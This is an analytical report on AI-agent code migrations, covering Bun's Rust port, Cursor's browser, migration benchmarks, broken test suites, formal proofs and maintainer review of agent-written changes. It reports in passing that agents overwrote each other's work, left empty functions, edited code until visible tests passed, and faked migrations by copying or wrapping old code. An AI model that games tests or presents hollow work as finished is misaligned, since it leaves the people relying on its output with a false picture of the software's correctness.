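When the agents made a mistake, he usually corrected the instructions that had led to it and let them redo the work. It's fair to say that the agents wrote the code, but not that they did the project on their own, because he stepped in after they had begun to destroy each other's work and fill in empty functions. Other people might have noticed those problems too, but choosing a translation that Bun's team could accept took knowledge of Bun.

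He says the discussion behind the guide took three hours but gives no total for everything else. The difference between 40 hours and 150 would matter a great deal to a company planning a similar port. It is also unclear from the phrase "one engineer" how much his colleagues helped.

### What the numbers count

The agents made 6,778 commits, or 6,502 without those that only merged other work. A commit can be a one-line correction or a hundred thousand new lines, so the total mainly shows how busy the agents were. The number of agents peaked at 64, but most hours on 10 May had only a few commits, so multiplying 64 agents by 11 days would probably overstate the work a good deal.

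The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. That covers the work up to the merge, but not Sumner's time or the security reviews and fixes that came later. Willison points out that Sumner and the rest of the team didn't have to pay this, because Anthropic's employees get their tokens free. Orosz adds that the cost to Anthropic was lower than the list price. Another company could reasonably use $165,000 as a first guess at the bill for a similar port, but it would be risking its own money without knowing whether the port would work. Sumner compares the cost with three engineers working for a year, which is his own estimate.

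### Who gains from the story

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model that did the port. Sumner discloses this in the first lines of his account, where he also says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for "much of" the work. He doesn't name the model or models that did the rest.

Anthropic also had a strong reason to want the port to work, because its own coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun. This conflict of interest doesn't make the account false, but it is a reason to separate what anyone can check from what rests on Sumner's word. The code, tests and commit log are public. His hours, the token count, the choice of models and how much code he read are not, so a sceptic should concentrate on those.

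The result was harder to check at first because the model was unreleased. In May, it was stronger evidence of what Anthropic could do than of what its customers could do. When Orosz met Sumner, shortly before the account came out in July, Fable was unavailable because of US export controls. Outsiders can use Fable now, so they could attempt a port of their own.

Sumner had not seemed sure of success. After the porting guide appeared on Hacker News on 5 May, he wrote in the thread *Bun is being ported from Zig to Rust* that the code didn't work and that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". He merged the code nine days later, and news reports quoted his remark, including *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (Anderson, 2026).

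He was right that the code didn't work, since the 16,000 compiler errors were still unfixed. In the same comment he said he wanted to learn, among other things, whether a Rust version could pass Bun's existing tests and whether people could maintain it. Because he named the main test of success before he knew the result, passing it is more convincing. But he could also have dropped the project without losing much. If he had, there would probably have been no long article about it in July, and someone counting published ports would have missed a failure.

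### Cursor's browser "from scratch"

By contrast, readers had to reconstruct for themselves much of how Cursor made its browser, FastRender. In January 2026, Lin described "building a web browser from scratch" and linked to the code, but he didn't explain how to build the program or what would count as success. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, posted that it "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post had more than 6 million views. The article's headline includes the words "with no human help".

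Two days after Lin's report, a programmer tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly either. embedding-shapes granted that Cursor had never explicitly said the browser worked, but thought the report gave that impression, and that the browser should at least compile and be able to display a trivial web page.

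The critic went too far in also suspecting that the browser had never compiled. Lin told Willison that at the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour. At that rate, 100 commits cover a few minutes. Lin had also chosen to let agents commit code with small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have delayed the other agents.

After the criticism, Lin merged a newer version that fixed the build. Willison followed the new instructions on 19 January and got a working browser. It displayed his own site mostly correctly, and Google's home page with a huge plus sign near the search button. So the browser was real, but the critic was right that readers couldn't confirm this from what Cursor first published. Another commenter asked Lin what he had done to fix the build and who had made certain commits. If a person made the repairs, the claim of "no human help"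 isn't true of the version Willison ran.

It is also true of the earlier work only in the narrow sense that people could stop a run but not steer it once it had started. But Lin had begun the browser as a personal project in November, and the research project lasted about three weeks. In that time he developed the harness alongside the browser, gave the agents the official web standards, and had them compare screenshots with reference images.

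People disagreed most about whether the agents had built the browser "from scratch". Some critics said that the agents had merely combined Servo, an existing browser engine, with other people's libraries. The browser did use parts of Servo to read web pages and match style rules to them, and it used the Taffy library to arrange some page layouts. Lin replied that agents were writing many of the main parts themselves, including the JavaScript engine, although JavaScript was switched off when he showed the browser to Willison. He conceded that they could have written some of the borrowed parts too. The agents had chosen nearly all the libraries, and he had never told them which parts to write themselves. One agent brought in an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing a new one.

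Even the number of lines depends on what people count. Lin's report said over a million, and Cursor's chief operating officer later said 1.3 million. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reports 3.16 million, which includes other people's code, test data and the agents' scratch files. A firm that assesses software quality equated the 3.16 million lines with about 110 years of one person's work, much of which the agents can't have done. The firm also ranked the code's ease of maintenance in the bottom 5% of the systems it compares. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, thought the design could never support a real browser engine.

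The critic then built a browser too, with one agent, in three days. It has 20,000 lines of code and uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reports trying it and being impressed. The two browsers have different features, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the smaller project is a good reason not to treat a million lines, or 2,000 agents, as a measure of achievement.

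### What a campaign report should disclose

The checklist below covers what a reader needs to reconstruct a campaign, and what the first reports on Bun and on Cursor's browser provided.

| What to disclose | Sumner on Bun | Lin on the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Starting materials: existing code, tests, specifications, earlier preparation | Yes, in detail | Only "from scratch" |
| Borrowed code: what the agents copied, imported or left in place, counted separately from what they wrote | Names the main C and C++ libraries that stayed | No |
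| Models and harness, including any that outsiders can't use | Mostly; doesn't name every model | In outline |
| People: who they were, what they knew, what they did and for how many hours | Yes, except for total hours | Describes the harness design, but not the people's hours |
| Cost: tokens, price, machines, staff time, and who paid | Tokens and list price up to the merge | "Trillions of tokens"; no price or staff time |
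| Standard of success, and when someone set it | All existing tests pass on every platform | No |
| Changes to the tests, with reasons | None skipped or deleted; no list of edits | No |
| A version that outsiders can build, with instructions | Yes | Code only; instructions came after the criticism |
| Abandoned attempts: failed runs, restarts, and similar projects that never finished | False starts within the port; nothing on other ports | Failed ways of coordinating agents; nothing on failed browser runs |
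| Interests: who employs the writer, and who sells the tools | Yes, in the first lines | Clear from the company's website |

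## Testing whether the delivered software is correct

The ferry company's new booking program passes all 4,000 tests, so Ines and Paul know that it gives the expected answers to those 4,000 sets of inputs, in the build they tested and on the machines they used. If no test includes a coach party that books in one season and travels in the next, they don't know what the program would charge that party. And if a test expects the wrong fare, the program must produce that wrong fare to pass.

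Programmers build up a test suite over years, often adding a test after fixing a bug. An old suite is therefore best at catching the mistakes people made in the old language, and agents translating a program make different ones. Agents can also read the tests and keep editing until everything passes, which is part of why Lattner doubted that Carlini's compiler would do well outside its test suite. Hiding some tests from the agents solves that problem, but not another that is specific to migrations.

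### An untouched program gets full marks

When a benchmark asks an agent to fix a bug, at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it, so passing the tests shows that the agent did something. A migration, however, starts from a program that already works. If the expected answers come from that program, an agent that returns it unchanged scores 100%, however many tests there are. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this problem "blindness" and present a benchmark designed to avoid it.

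The benchmark has 20 migrations of real open-source projects, from an 803-line file-upload server to the 358,000-line database SQLite. Seven change the programming language, seven replace the framework an application depends on, three move a program to another platform, and three replace the build tools that turn source code into an installable package. The agent gets the original code, the tools for both the old and the new technology, written requirements and 6 to 30 hours. It has no internet access or human help, and it never sees the tests.

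Eight models took part, some at several levels of reasoning effort, which made 26 configurations. Each configuration attempted each migration once, for 520 runs. The finished code then went through three stages:

1. In the migration audit, a model reads the old and new code and answers five to ten questions about the project, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times and the majority counts. It has to cite evidence in the code for every failure. The audit catches agents that copied a C file under a new name, or wrote a thin Rust wrapper that hands all the work to the old C.
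2. The new program has to pass every one of the fixed checks, of which there are 130,118 across the 20 projects. The researchers recorded the expected answers by running the original. They also scored each original against its own answers, and refused to use a project until it got full marks.
3. Six coding agents get an hour each to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. Five search an assigned area and the sixth can look anywhere. Their opinions don't count. An agent has to supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the result has to repeat three times.

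The third stage is a search for counterexamples, and it produces the only partial credit in the scoring formula:

score = A × B × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)

A is 1 if the new version passes the audit and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if it passes every fixed check and 0 otherwise. s is the number of searching agents that found no difference. A migration scores 0.7 if it passes the first two stages and three of the six searching agents find no difference. The benchmark counts a migration as accepted only if all six find no difference.

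### From 520 runs to 28

Of the 520 runs, 340 passed the audit, 88 of those passed every fixed check, and 28 of those 88 survived the search. Those 28 are 5.4% of all runs. In 13 of the 20 projects, no model produced an accepted migration.

With the fixed checks alone, 118 runs would have tied for first place. Thirty of them hadn't properly migrated the program, and another 60 contained a difference that an agent could demonstrate, typically within about 17 minutes. Only about a quarter of the runs with perfect test results were therefore sound migrations.

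Average pass rates were even less informative. Kimi K3 had the highest average, passing 93.9% of the checks, but only two of its 20 migrations were good enough to accept. Claude Opus 5, in its best configuration, averaged 92.8% and produced five acceptable migrations, at about $75 per project. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 89.1% and produced none, at less than $3 per project.

Most of the differences the searching agents found were in cases nobody would think to test. In ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, the new version sent an upload request with one extra space to a different part of the program than the original did. In a library for reading configuration files, the original accepted a comma before the fractions of a second in a date, but the new version treated the same date as ordinary text. After one settings change, the original SQLite deleted two temporary files and the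 new version deleted one.

The 5.4% result is a poor estimate of the chance that a campaign like Bun's will succeed. The benchmark's agents worked alone and couldn't see the tests, while Sumner watched his agents for most of 11 days and let them work through the test failures. Claude Fable 5, the model that did much of his port, wasn't among the eight tested. No human engineers attempted the same migrations, so nobody knows how often six determined searchers would find a fault in human work. The benchmark is better evidence about tests than about agents, because its finding that most of the migrations with perfect test scores still had a fault doesn't depend on how the agents wrote the code.

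The audit's scores also depend on a judgment about what a migration is for. Five runs translated cmark, a C library that converts formatted text, into Rust and passed all 4,184 checks. They scored zero because they had copied the C almost statement by statement, including its manual memory management, so the new code had little of the safety that is the usual reason to choose Rust. Sumner also chose a close translation, but by July only about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that Rust's compiler can't check. Anyone judging whether a port to Rust achieved its purpose needs to know the share of unsafe code as well as the test results.

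### Why 99% is so far from 100%

Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, 36% passed at least 99.9%, and 26% passed all of them. Carlini's compiler, which passed 99% of the tests in most of its test suites, would have scored zero under these rules.

The percentage of checks passed can be a poor guide to how much a failure matters. One project, a blogging site, had 21,769 checks, so a version that passed 99% of them could still fail more than 200. Four models failed only one check, because the original site put a # in the address of its home page and theirs didn't. According to Hong and colleagues, that difference would break every bookmark and shared link to the site. In another project, a cryptography library, five models passed 380 of 381 checks. They failed the check for the library's description, which was missing from the package, so the library's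 public page would have been blank.

Easy checks also raise the percentage. Hundreds of them may test the same few functions, so an agent that gets those functions right passes all of those checks. The last few failures tend to occur where the old program does something unusual.

All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for a library that other programs will use without anyone checking its answers. If they call it a million times a day and it's wrong once in a thousand calls, it gives a thousand wrong answers daily. This scoring is less useful for measuring how much work remains. Someone who sees that the description is missing can probably restore it in minutes, and 18 runs in the benchmark failed only one check. A company with a good test suite and a programmer to fix the failures could get a lot of value from a migration that scored zero on the benchmark.

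### Results by type of migration

| What changed | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Also survived the search | Accepted | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 7.7% | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 5.1% | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 7.7% | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 2.2% | 5.6 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 | 5.4% | 13.4 |

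Agents replacing build tools change little of the product's own code, so they usually pass the fixed checks. But searchers then found a fault in the work of 28 of the 34 that passed. Agents rewriting a program in another language change all of its code, and 88 of the 100 that passed the audit failed the fixed checks.

These categories are small, and a few projects account for most of the successes. Nine of the 14 accepted framework migrations were of the 803-line upload server. All six accepted build-tool changes came from one project, as did all four accepted platform migrations. Three of the four accepted language migrations went from JavaScript to TypeScript, which is essentially JavaScript with added type information. Neither of the two migrations to Rust, one from C and one from JavaScript, produced an accepted version in 52 attempts.

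### Checking the graders

The audit depends on a model's judgement, so the researchers compared it with people's. Two software engineering researchers judged 156 runs from six of the projects without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements the model was stricter, and 12 of those 14 runs failed the fixed checks anyway. So in that sample, the audit may have wrongly eliminated at most two runs.

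The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same answer all three times to 96.3% of the questions. But because one failed question is enough to eliminate a run, 35 of the 340 runs that passed depended on at least one two-to-one vote. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, but its audits didn't seem biased towards GPT models. It passed 57.1% of their runs and 72.5% of the others.

Stronger searchers broke many more migrations. Two of the six used Claude Opus 5 and broke 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 migrations they examined. The other four used weaker models and each broke between 21.6% and 26.1%. Without the two strongest searchers, 46 migrations would have counted as accepted instead of 28. Anyone who reports finding no differences should therefore state who searched and for how long.

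People can also search for differences by replaying real inputs through both programs and comparing the answers, which lets them estimate a limit on how often the programs disagree. If the two programs disagree on a share p of bookings, the chance that n randomly chosen bookings reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)^n. With 30,000 bookings, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 10,000. If Ines and Paul replay 30,000 past bookings and find no difference, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. The replay would very likely have found the travel agency's missing discount before the agency did. It is much weaker evidence about bookings unlike those of the past, such as the first ones under a new tariff.

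### Two of Bun's 19 regressions

Bun's port had passed its whole test suite, but by 8 July 2026 Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One involved an assertion, a line that checks something the programmer believes must be true and stops the program if it isn't. In Bun's Zig code, the assertion added a file to the records that Bun's development server uses for hot reloading, which updates a web page while a programmer edits it, and then checked that the file was in the right position. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file before checking its position.

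The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which looks almost identical. But Rust leaves these assertions out of release builds, the optimized versions that users get, so the step that added the file disappeared along with the check. This broke hot reloading in certain projects that used React, a library for building web pages. The bug did not appear in debug builds, which programmers use while they work.

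Sumner doesn't explain why the tests missed this. A test on a debug build could not have caught it, and one on a release build would have caught it only if it used the right kind of React page and then made a change that caused the server to discard a file it had already reloaded.

The other regression was in a table where Bun stores long filenames. When the first part of the table is full, Bun adds blocks, which each held 2,048 names in the Zig version. The port used 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but none did. The table's capacity fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects needed more.

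This also exposed an older mistake. The Zig code miscounted by one at the end of the table, and the agents had copied the error. The error had hardly mattered when the end was 8.4 million names away, but now people were reaching the end, and Bun crashed. The Zig version might have done worse in the same position, because on Mac and Linux it didn't check for writing past the end of a list and could have overwritten other data without warning.

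A test would have caught the smaller table only if it created more than 270,000 long filenames, and there was little reason to write such a test when the limit was 8.4 million. Comparing the two versions on ordinary projects wouldn't have caught it either. A text search for unfinished placeholders might have found the problem in seconds, because the comment was still in the code. Someone who knew both languages could also have listed every assertion that changes something. These checks take little effort, but a test suite written for the old program won't include them.

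The true number of regressions is at least 19, since that figure includes only those people had noticed. When Sumner published it, the Rust version was available as a preview and inside Claude Code, and the full release was six weeks away. He also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Some of those fixes came from extra work after the port, so subtracting 19 from 128 doesn't measure the benefit of changing languages.

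### Can a suite that missed old bugs catch new ones?

A day later, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) how the test suite could be good enough to catch every bug in a million lines of "unreviewed" new code when it had missed so many in the old code. "Unreviewed" is fair if it means that no person had read most of the new code, though AI reviewers had.

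One answer is that the port was a close translation, so the tests only had to show whether the Rust version matched the Zig version. If both versions share a bug, the Rust version is still incorrect, but the bug isn't evidence that the port went wrong.

I think this answers about half of Kelley's objection.

The gaps that hid the old bugs also hid 19 new differences. Besides matching the old version, Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. The evidence on memory bugs comes from Rust's compiler and from measurements. For example, building the same project 2,000 times in one process used 6,745 MB of memory in the last Zig version and 609 MB in the new one.

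AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a blog post that uses two AI models as technical arbiters, strongly supports the port. It praises the separate reviewers, the trial run, and the tests, which don't depend on the language Bun is written in. But it concedes that the tests may have missed some of the harder rules the code has to obey.

The other answer to Kelley is that Bun's team added more checks after the merge. It ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and detects crashes. By July, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests with fixes.

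In August, Bun (2026) announced that version 1.4 runs 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace, on every commit. These tests are a particularly good response to Kelley because other people wrote them for a different program, so they are less likely to share the gaps in Bun's own tests. Bun doesn't pass all of Node's tests. For example, it passes 403 of 415 for one web module and 191 of 224 for encrypted connections.

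All of this came after Sumner merged the port in May, so it supports the decision to release the new version in August better than the decision to merge. Kelley's objection is strongest against the claim that the original test run was enough on its own.

### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail correct software. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce past changes to real projects and are graded with tests. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark after finding serious flaws in an earlier one.

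An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI investigators then examined those tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

Some of the tests check for details that are missing from the instructions. For instance, a test might call a new function by the exact name the original programmer chose, and fail an agent that wrote a working function with another name. Other instructions leave out requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests are also too weak, so an incomplete change passes. The engineers noticed weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI investigators noticed them in 4.1%.

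The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, or the tests may have been too easy. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but its findings also cast doubt on some of the successes.

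The same problem comes up whenever a test fails during a campaign, because someone has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong. For example, Bun's test for deeply nested data failed because the new version had improved. An agent told to make every test pass shouldn't decide alone which one is wrong, since editing the test may be the easiest way to make it pass.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

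Even 100 billion fuzzing runs try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but a formal proof can cover all of them. The proof starts with a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and a mathematical model of the computer that will run the program. It then shows, step by step, that the program always meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step.

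Proving software correct used to be too expensive for almost everyone. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for AI. A model's mistakes do no harm, he argues, because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

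Claude began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which pass arbitrary data to part of a library to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project turned these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a failure. While doing so, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let data overflow the memory set aside for it. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof applies only to the fixed version, so users are no safer until they have that version.

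The proofs show that the test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points into the libraries. They don't cover functions that those tests never call, larger inputs, or concurrent programs.

They also concern code compiled for RISC-V processors, so they don't carry over automatically to x86. x86 is harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. The two companies believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

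The largest gap is that a program can meet this specification and still give wrong answers. For example, a payroll program could pay everybody nothing without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly notes that automated bug-finding tools rarely detect when a program breaks its own unwritten rules, because nothing visibly fails.

Software's answers can be proved correct when somebody has already written down what correct means. In the same project, according to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. Few companies have a standard like that for their booking or payroll software. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing these is now the hard part.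 They work for a company that sells verification, but the ferry port illustrates their point. If Ines specified the fares from memory, she would leave out the rounding error that the travel agency depends on.

Ideally, a port would come with a proof that the old and new programs behave identically on every input. Hong and colleagues considered this, but such a proof requires a mathematical account of how the two languages relate, which isn't available when agents rewrite a whole project in another language. They instead used the search by six agents, which was the strongest evidence they could get.

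### The order in which to run the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, and with any whose failure would make the rest a waste of time:

1. Build the new program from its source code on a clean machine, and run the tests on the original. If the original fails a test, find out why before using that test to judge the new version.
2. Audit the change. Confirm that the old implementation is gone from the build, search for unfinished placeholders, and ask for the reason behind every edited test.
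3. Run the full test suite on the release build for every platform, including some tests that the agents have never seen. For each failure, have someone who knows the software decide whether the program or the test is wrong.
4. Search for counterexamples. Replay real inputs through both versions, fuzz the parts that read outside data, and give the strongest available agents both sets of source code. Direct some of them to size limits and to places where the two languages look alike but behave differently.
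5. Prove properties of the parts where a failure would do the most damage, such as code that reads files from strangers. This comes late because editing the code can invalidate the proof.
6. Release a preview to users who can easily return to the old version, and count the regressions they report.

After any fix, go back to step 3, because the fix may have broken something that worked before.

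## Having maintainers review the work

Maintainers may reject a change even if it passes every test. Suppose an agent speeds up a ferry company's timetable page by storing copies of the timetables. All 4,000 tests pass, but the maintainer turns the change down because the company will retire the page in the spring, and until then somebody would have to clear the stored copies whenever a sailing time changed. The agent could not have learned this from the tests.

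### What maintainers look for

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, asked more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects what they would require before merging a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark. Besides working code, the maintainers wanted changes that leave unrelated files alone, follow the project's conventions, are easy to read and include useful tests. The benchmark checks an agent's new tests by running them on the old code, where they should fail. Each maintainer also marked some requirements as blockers, meaning that breaking one is enough to stop a merge.

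One task asks for a function to print warnings throughout a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the others straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will get there. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

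### METR's experiment

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) measures how often maintainers reject code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 changes that agents had written for 95 of the problems. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

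As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR told them that some of the changes came from people, but not which ones. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or requested corrections and gave a reason. Continuous integration couldn't run on such old versions of the projects, so METR told the reviewers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

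The main comparison counts a change as rejected if it failed the benchmark's tests. To check that this was fair, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes, which covered 27 problems. They found that a valid change had failed the tests for only one of the 27 problems.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers differ in taste and strictness, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose an agent's changes pass the tests on 60 problems out of 100, and maintainers accept 34 of them. The adjusted acceptance rate is 34% divided by 68%, or 50%. Every human change passes the tests, so the test score stays at 60%. The adjustment reduces the gap between tests and maintainers from 26 points to 10.

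Across the five models, the gap averaged 24.2 percentage points with the adjustment and 34.9 without it. METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for how inconsistent reviewers are.

The 68% figure comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could easily be from about 54% to 80%. In the example, that would put the adjusted rate between 63% and 43%, respectively. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But METR also asked the maintainers how far each change had got towards being mergeable, and tried counting anything above 80% of the way as a success. Even by that measure, the agents' scores were only about half their test scores.

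Some of the rejected changes had poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. Others passed the tests but broke something else in the project or didn't solve the intended problem. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its changes didn't solve the problem. On many tasks where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

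METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this weak evidence. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, and on scikit-learn the trend went the other way. The evidence for a gap between acceptance and test scores is much stronger, because the gap appeared in all three projects. It was 18 points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest.

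How capable a model looks depends heavily on the standard for success. When success meant passing the tests, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes. When a maintainer had to accept the change, the estimate fell to about 8 minutes. METR warns that the exact figures are unstable.

The study doesn't show that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The study also covers small changes (the human ones averaged about 17 lines) and its newest model dates from 2025, so it didn't test anything close to a 2026 model porting half a million lines.

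### Newer models and larger changes

Agents can now solve almost all the problems in this benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Subtracting METR's 24 points from 97 would be a mistake, because the newer models may write better code and also pass more tests.

Benchmarks that grade agents on what a maintainer would demand are the nearest thing to an update. On the 100 hardest tasks in the June version of FrontierCode, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all can still lose points for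 smaller faults, so the share of changes that pass every blocking criterion is at least as high as the score.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested models on changes closer in size to a substantial piece of work, with a median reference solution that changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but on 80 of the 100 tasks no model got full credit in all five of its runs. Snorkel AI (2026) uses another standard stricter than passing tests, which it calls a "tasteful" solution. In July, three leading models each produced tasteful solutions for 33 tasks, but only 13 of those tasks were common to all three.

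Cognition and Pigott both selected difficult tasks, so their scores don't measure what share of ordinary changes a maintainer would accept. They also use tests and AI models to grade the work against written criteria, without a maintainer reading each result. I think these benchmarks are good evidence that the best models of late 2026 still often fall short of a maintainer's standard on hard work, but they can't show whether METR's gap has grown or shrunk.

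Records of everyday work are hard to interpret. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who switched to a newer model, typically one that scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of their pull requests that got merged changed by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2). But projects were already merging more than 90% of these developers' changes within a week, so the share had little room to rise. And if developers repair or discard an agent's bad work before anyone else sees it, the merge rate partly measures how well they do that.

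### When the change is too large to read

At 500 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about a year of full-time work to read the million lines that Bun's port added.

Reviewers may also read less carefully when agents write a lot of code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used AI to help analyse blog posts and Reddit threads by programmers. Many complained that they had begun to skim because there was too much to read. Others said that polished code made them less wary, or that they couldn't work out why an agent had done something and had no author to ask. Agarwal and colleagues present these as hypotheses for others to test.

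Data from GitHub show why counting reviews isn't enough. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' changes without any human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's changes. But for 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who had looked was the one who ran the agent, compared with an equivalent figure of 21.5% for people's changes. Reviewers are also commenting less. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human comments per thousand lines had dropped by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes.

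**Sampling.** A reviewer who can't read everything can read a random sample. Bun's port covered 1,448 files. Suppose the 19 known regressions were in 19 different files, and a reviewer read 100 files chosen at random. The chance that the sample would include none of those 19 files is about one in four. If the reviewer recognises only half of the faults in the files they read, the chance of finding none is about one in two.

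Sampling works better for common problems, such as unreadable code. If 300 random files contain no serious fault, probably fewer than 1% of all files have one that the reviewer would recognise. But in a port of Bun's size, 1% is still 14 files. Reviewers who read files one at a time also tend to miss problems that span several files, such as two agents writing the same function in different places. It makes sense to add files where a mistake would do serious damage, such as those that handle logins or payments, and to count their results separately, because hand-picked files aren't representative of the rest.

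Reading the porting guide before the agents start, as Sumner did, uses a reviewer's time very efficiently, because one bad rule can spoil hundreds of files. A guide only sets out what the agents should do, though, so someone still has to check that they did it.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied how that can go wrong in nine of their own projects and subprojects, some of which produced books or papers instead of software. A person approved the specification, plan and task list before an agent carried out the tasks. A reviewing agent reported a blocking problem in the first version of 15 of 20 documents, but nobody confirmed that the problems were real.

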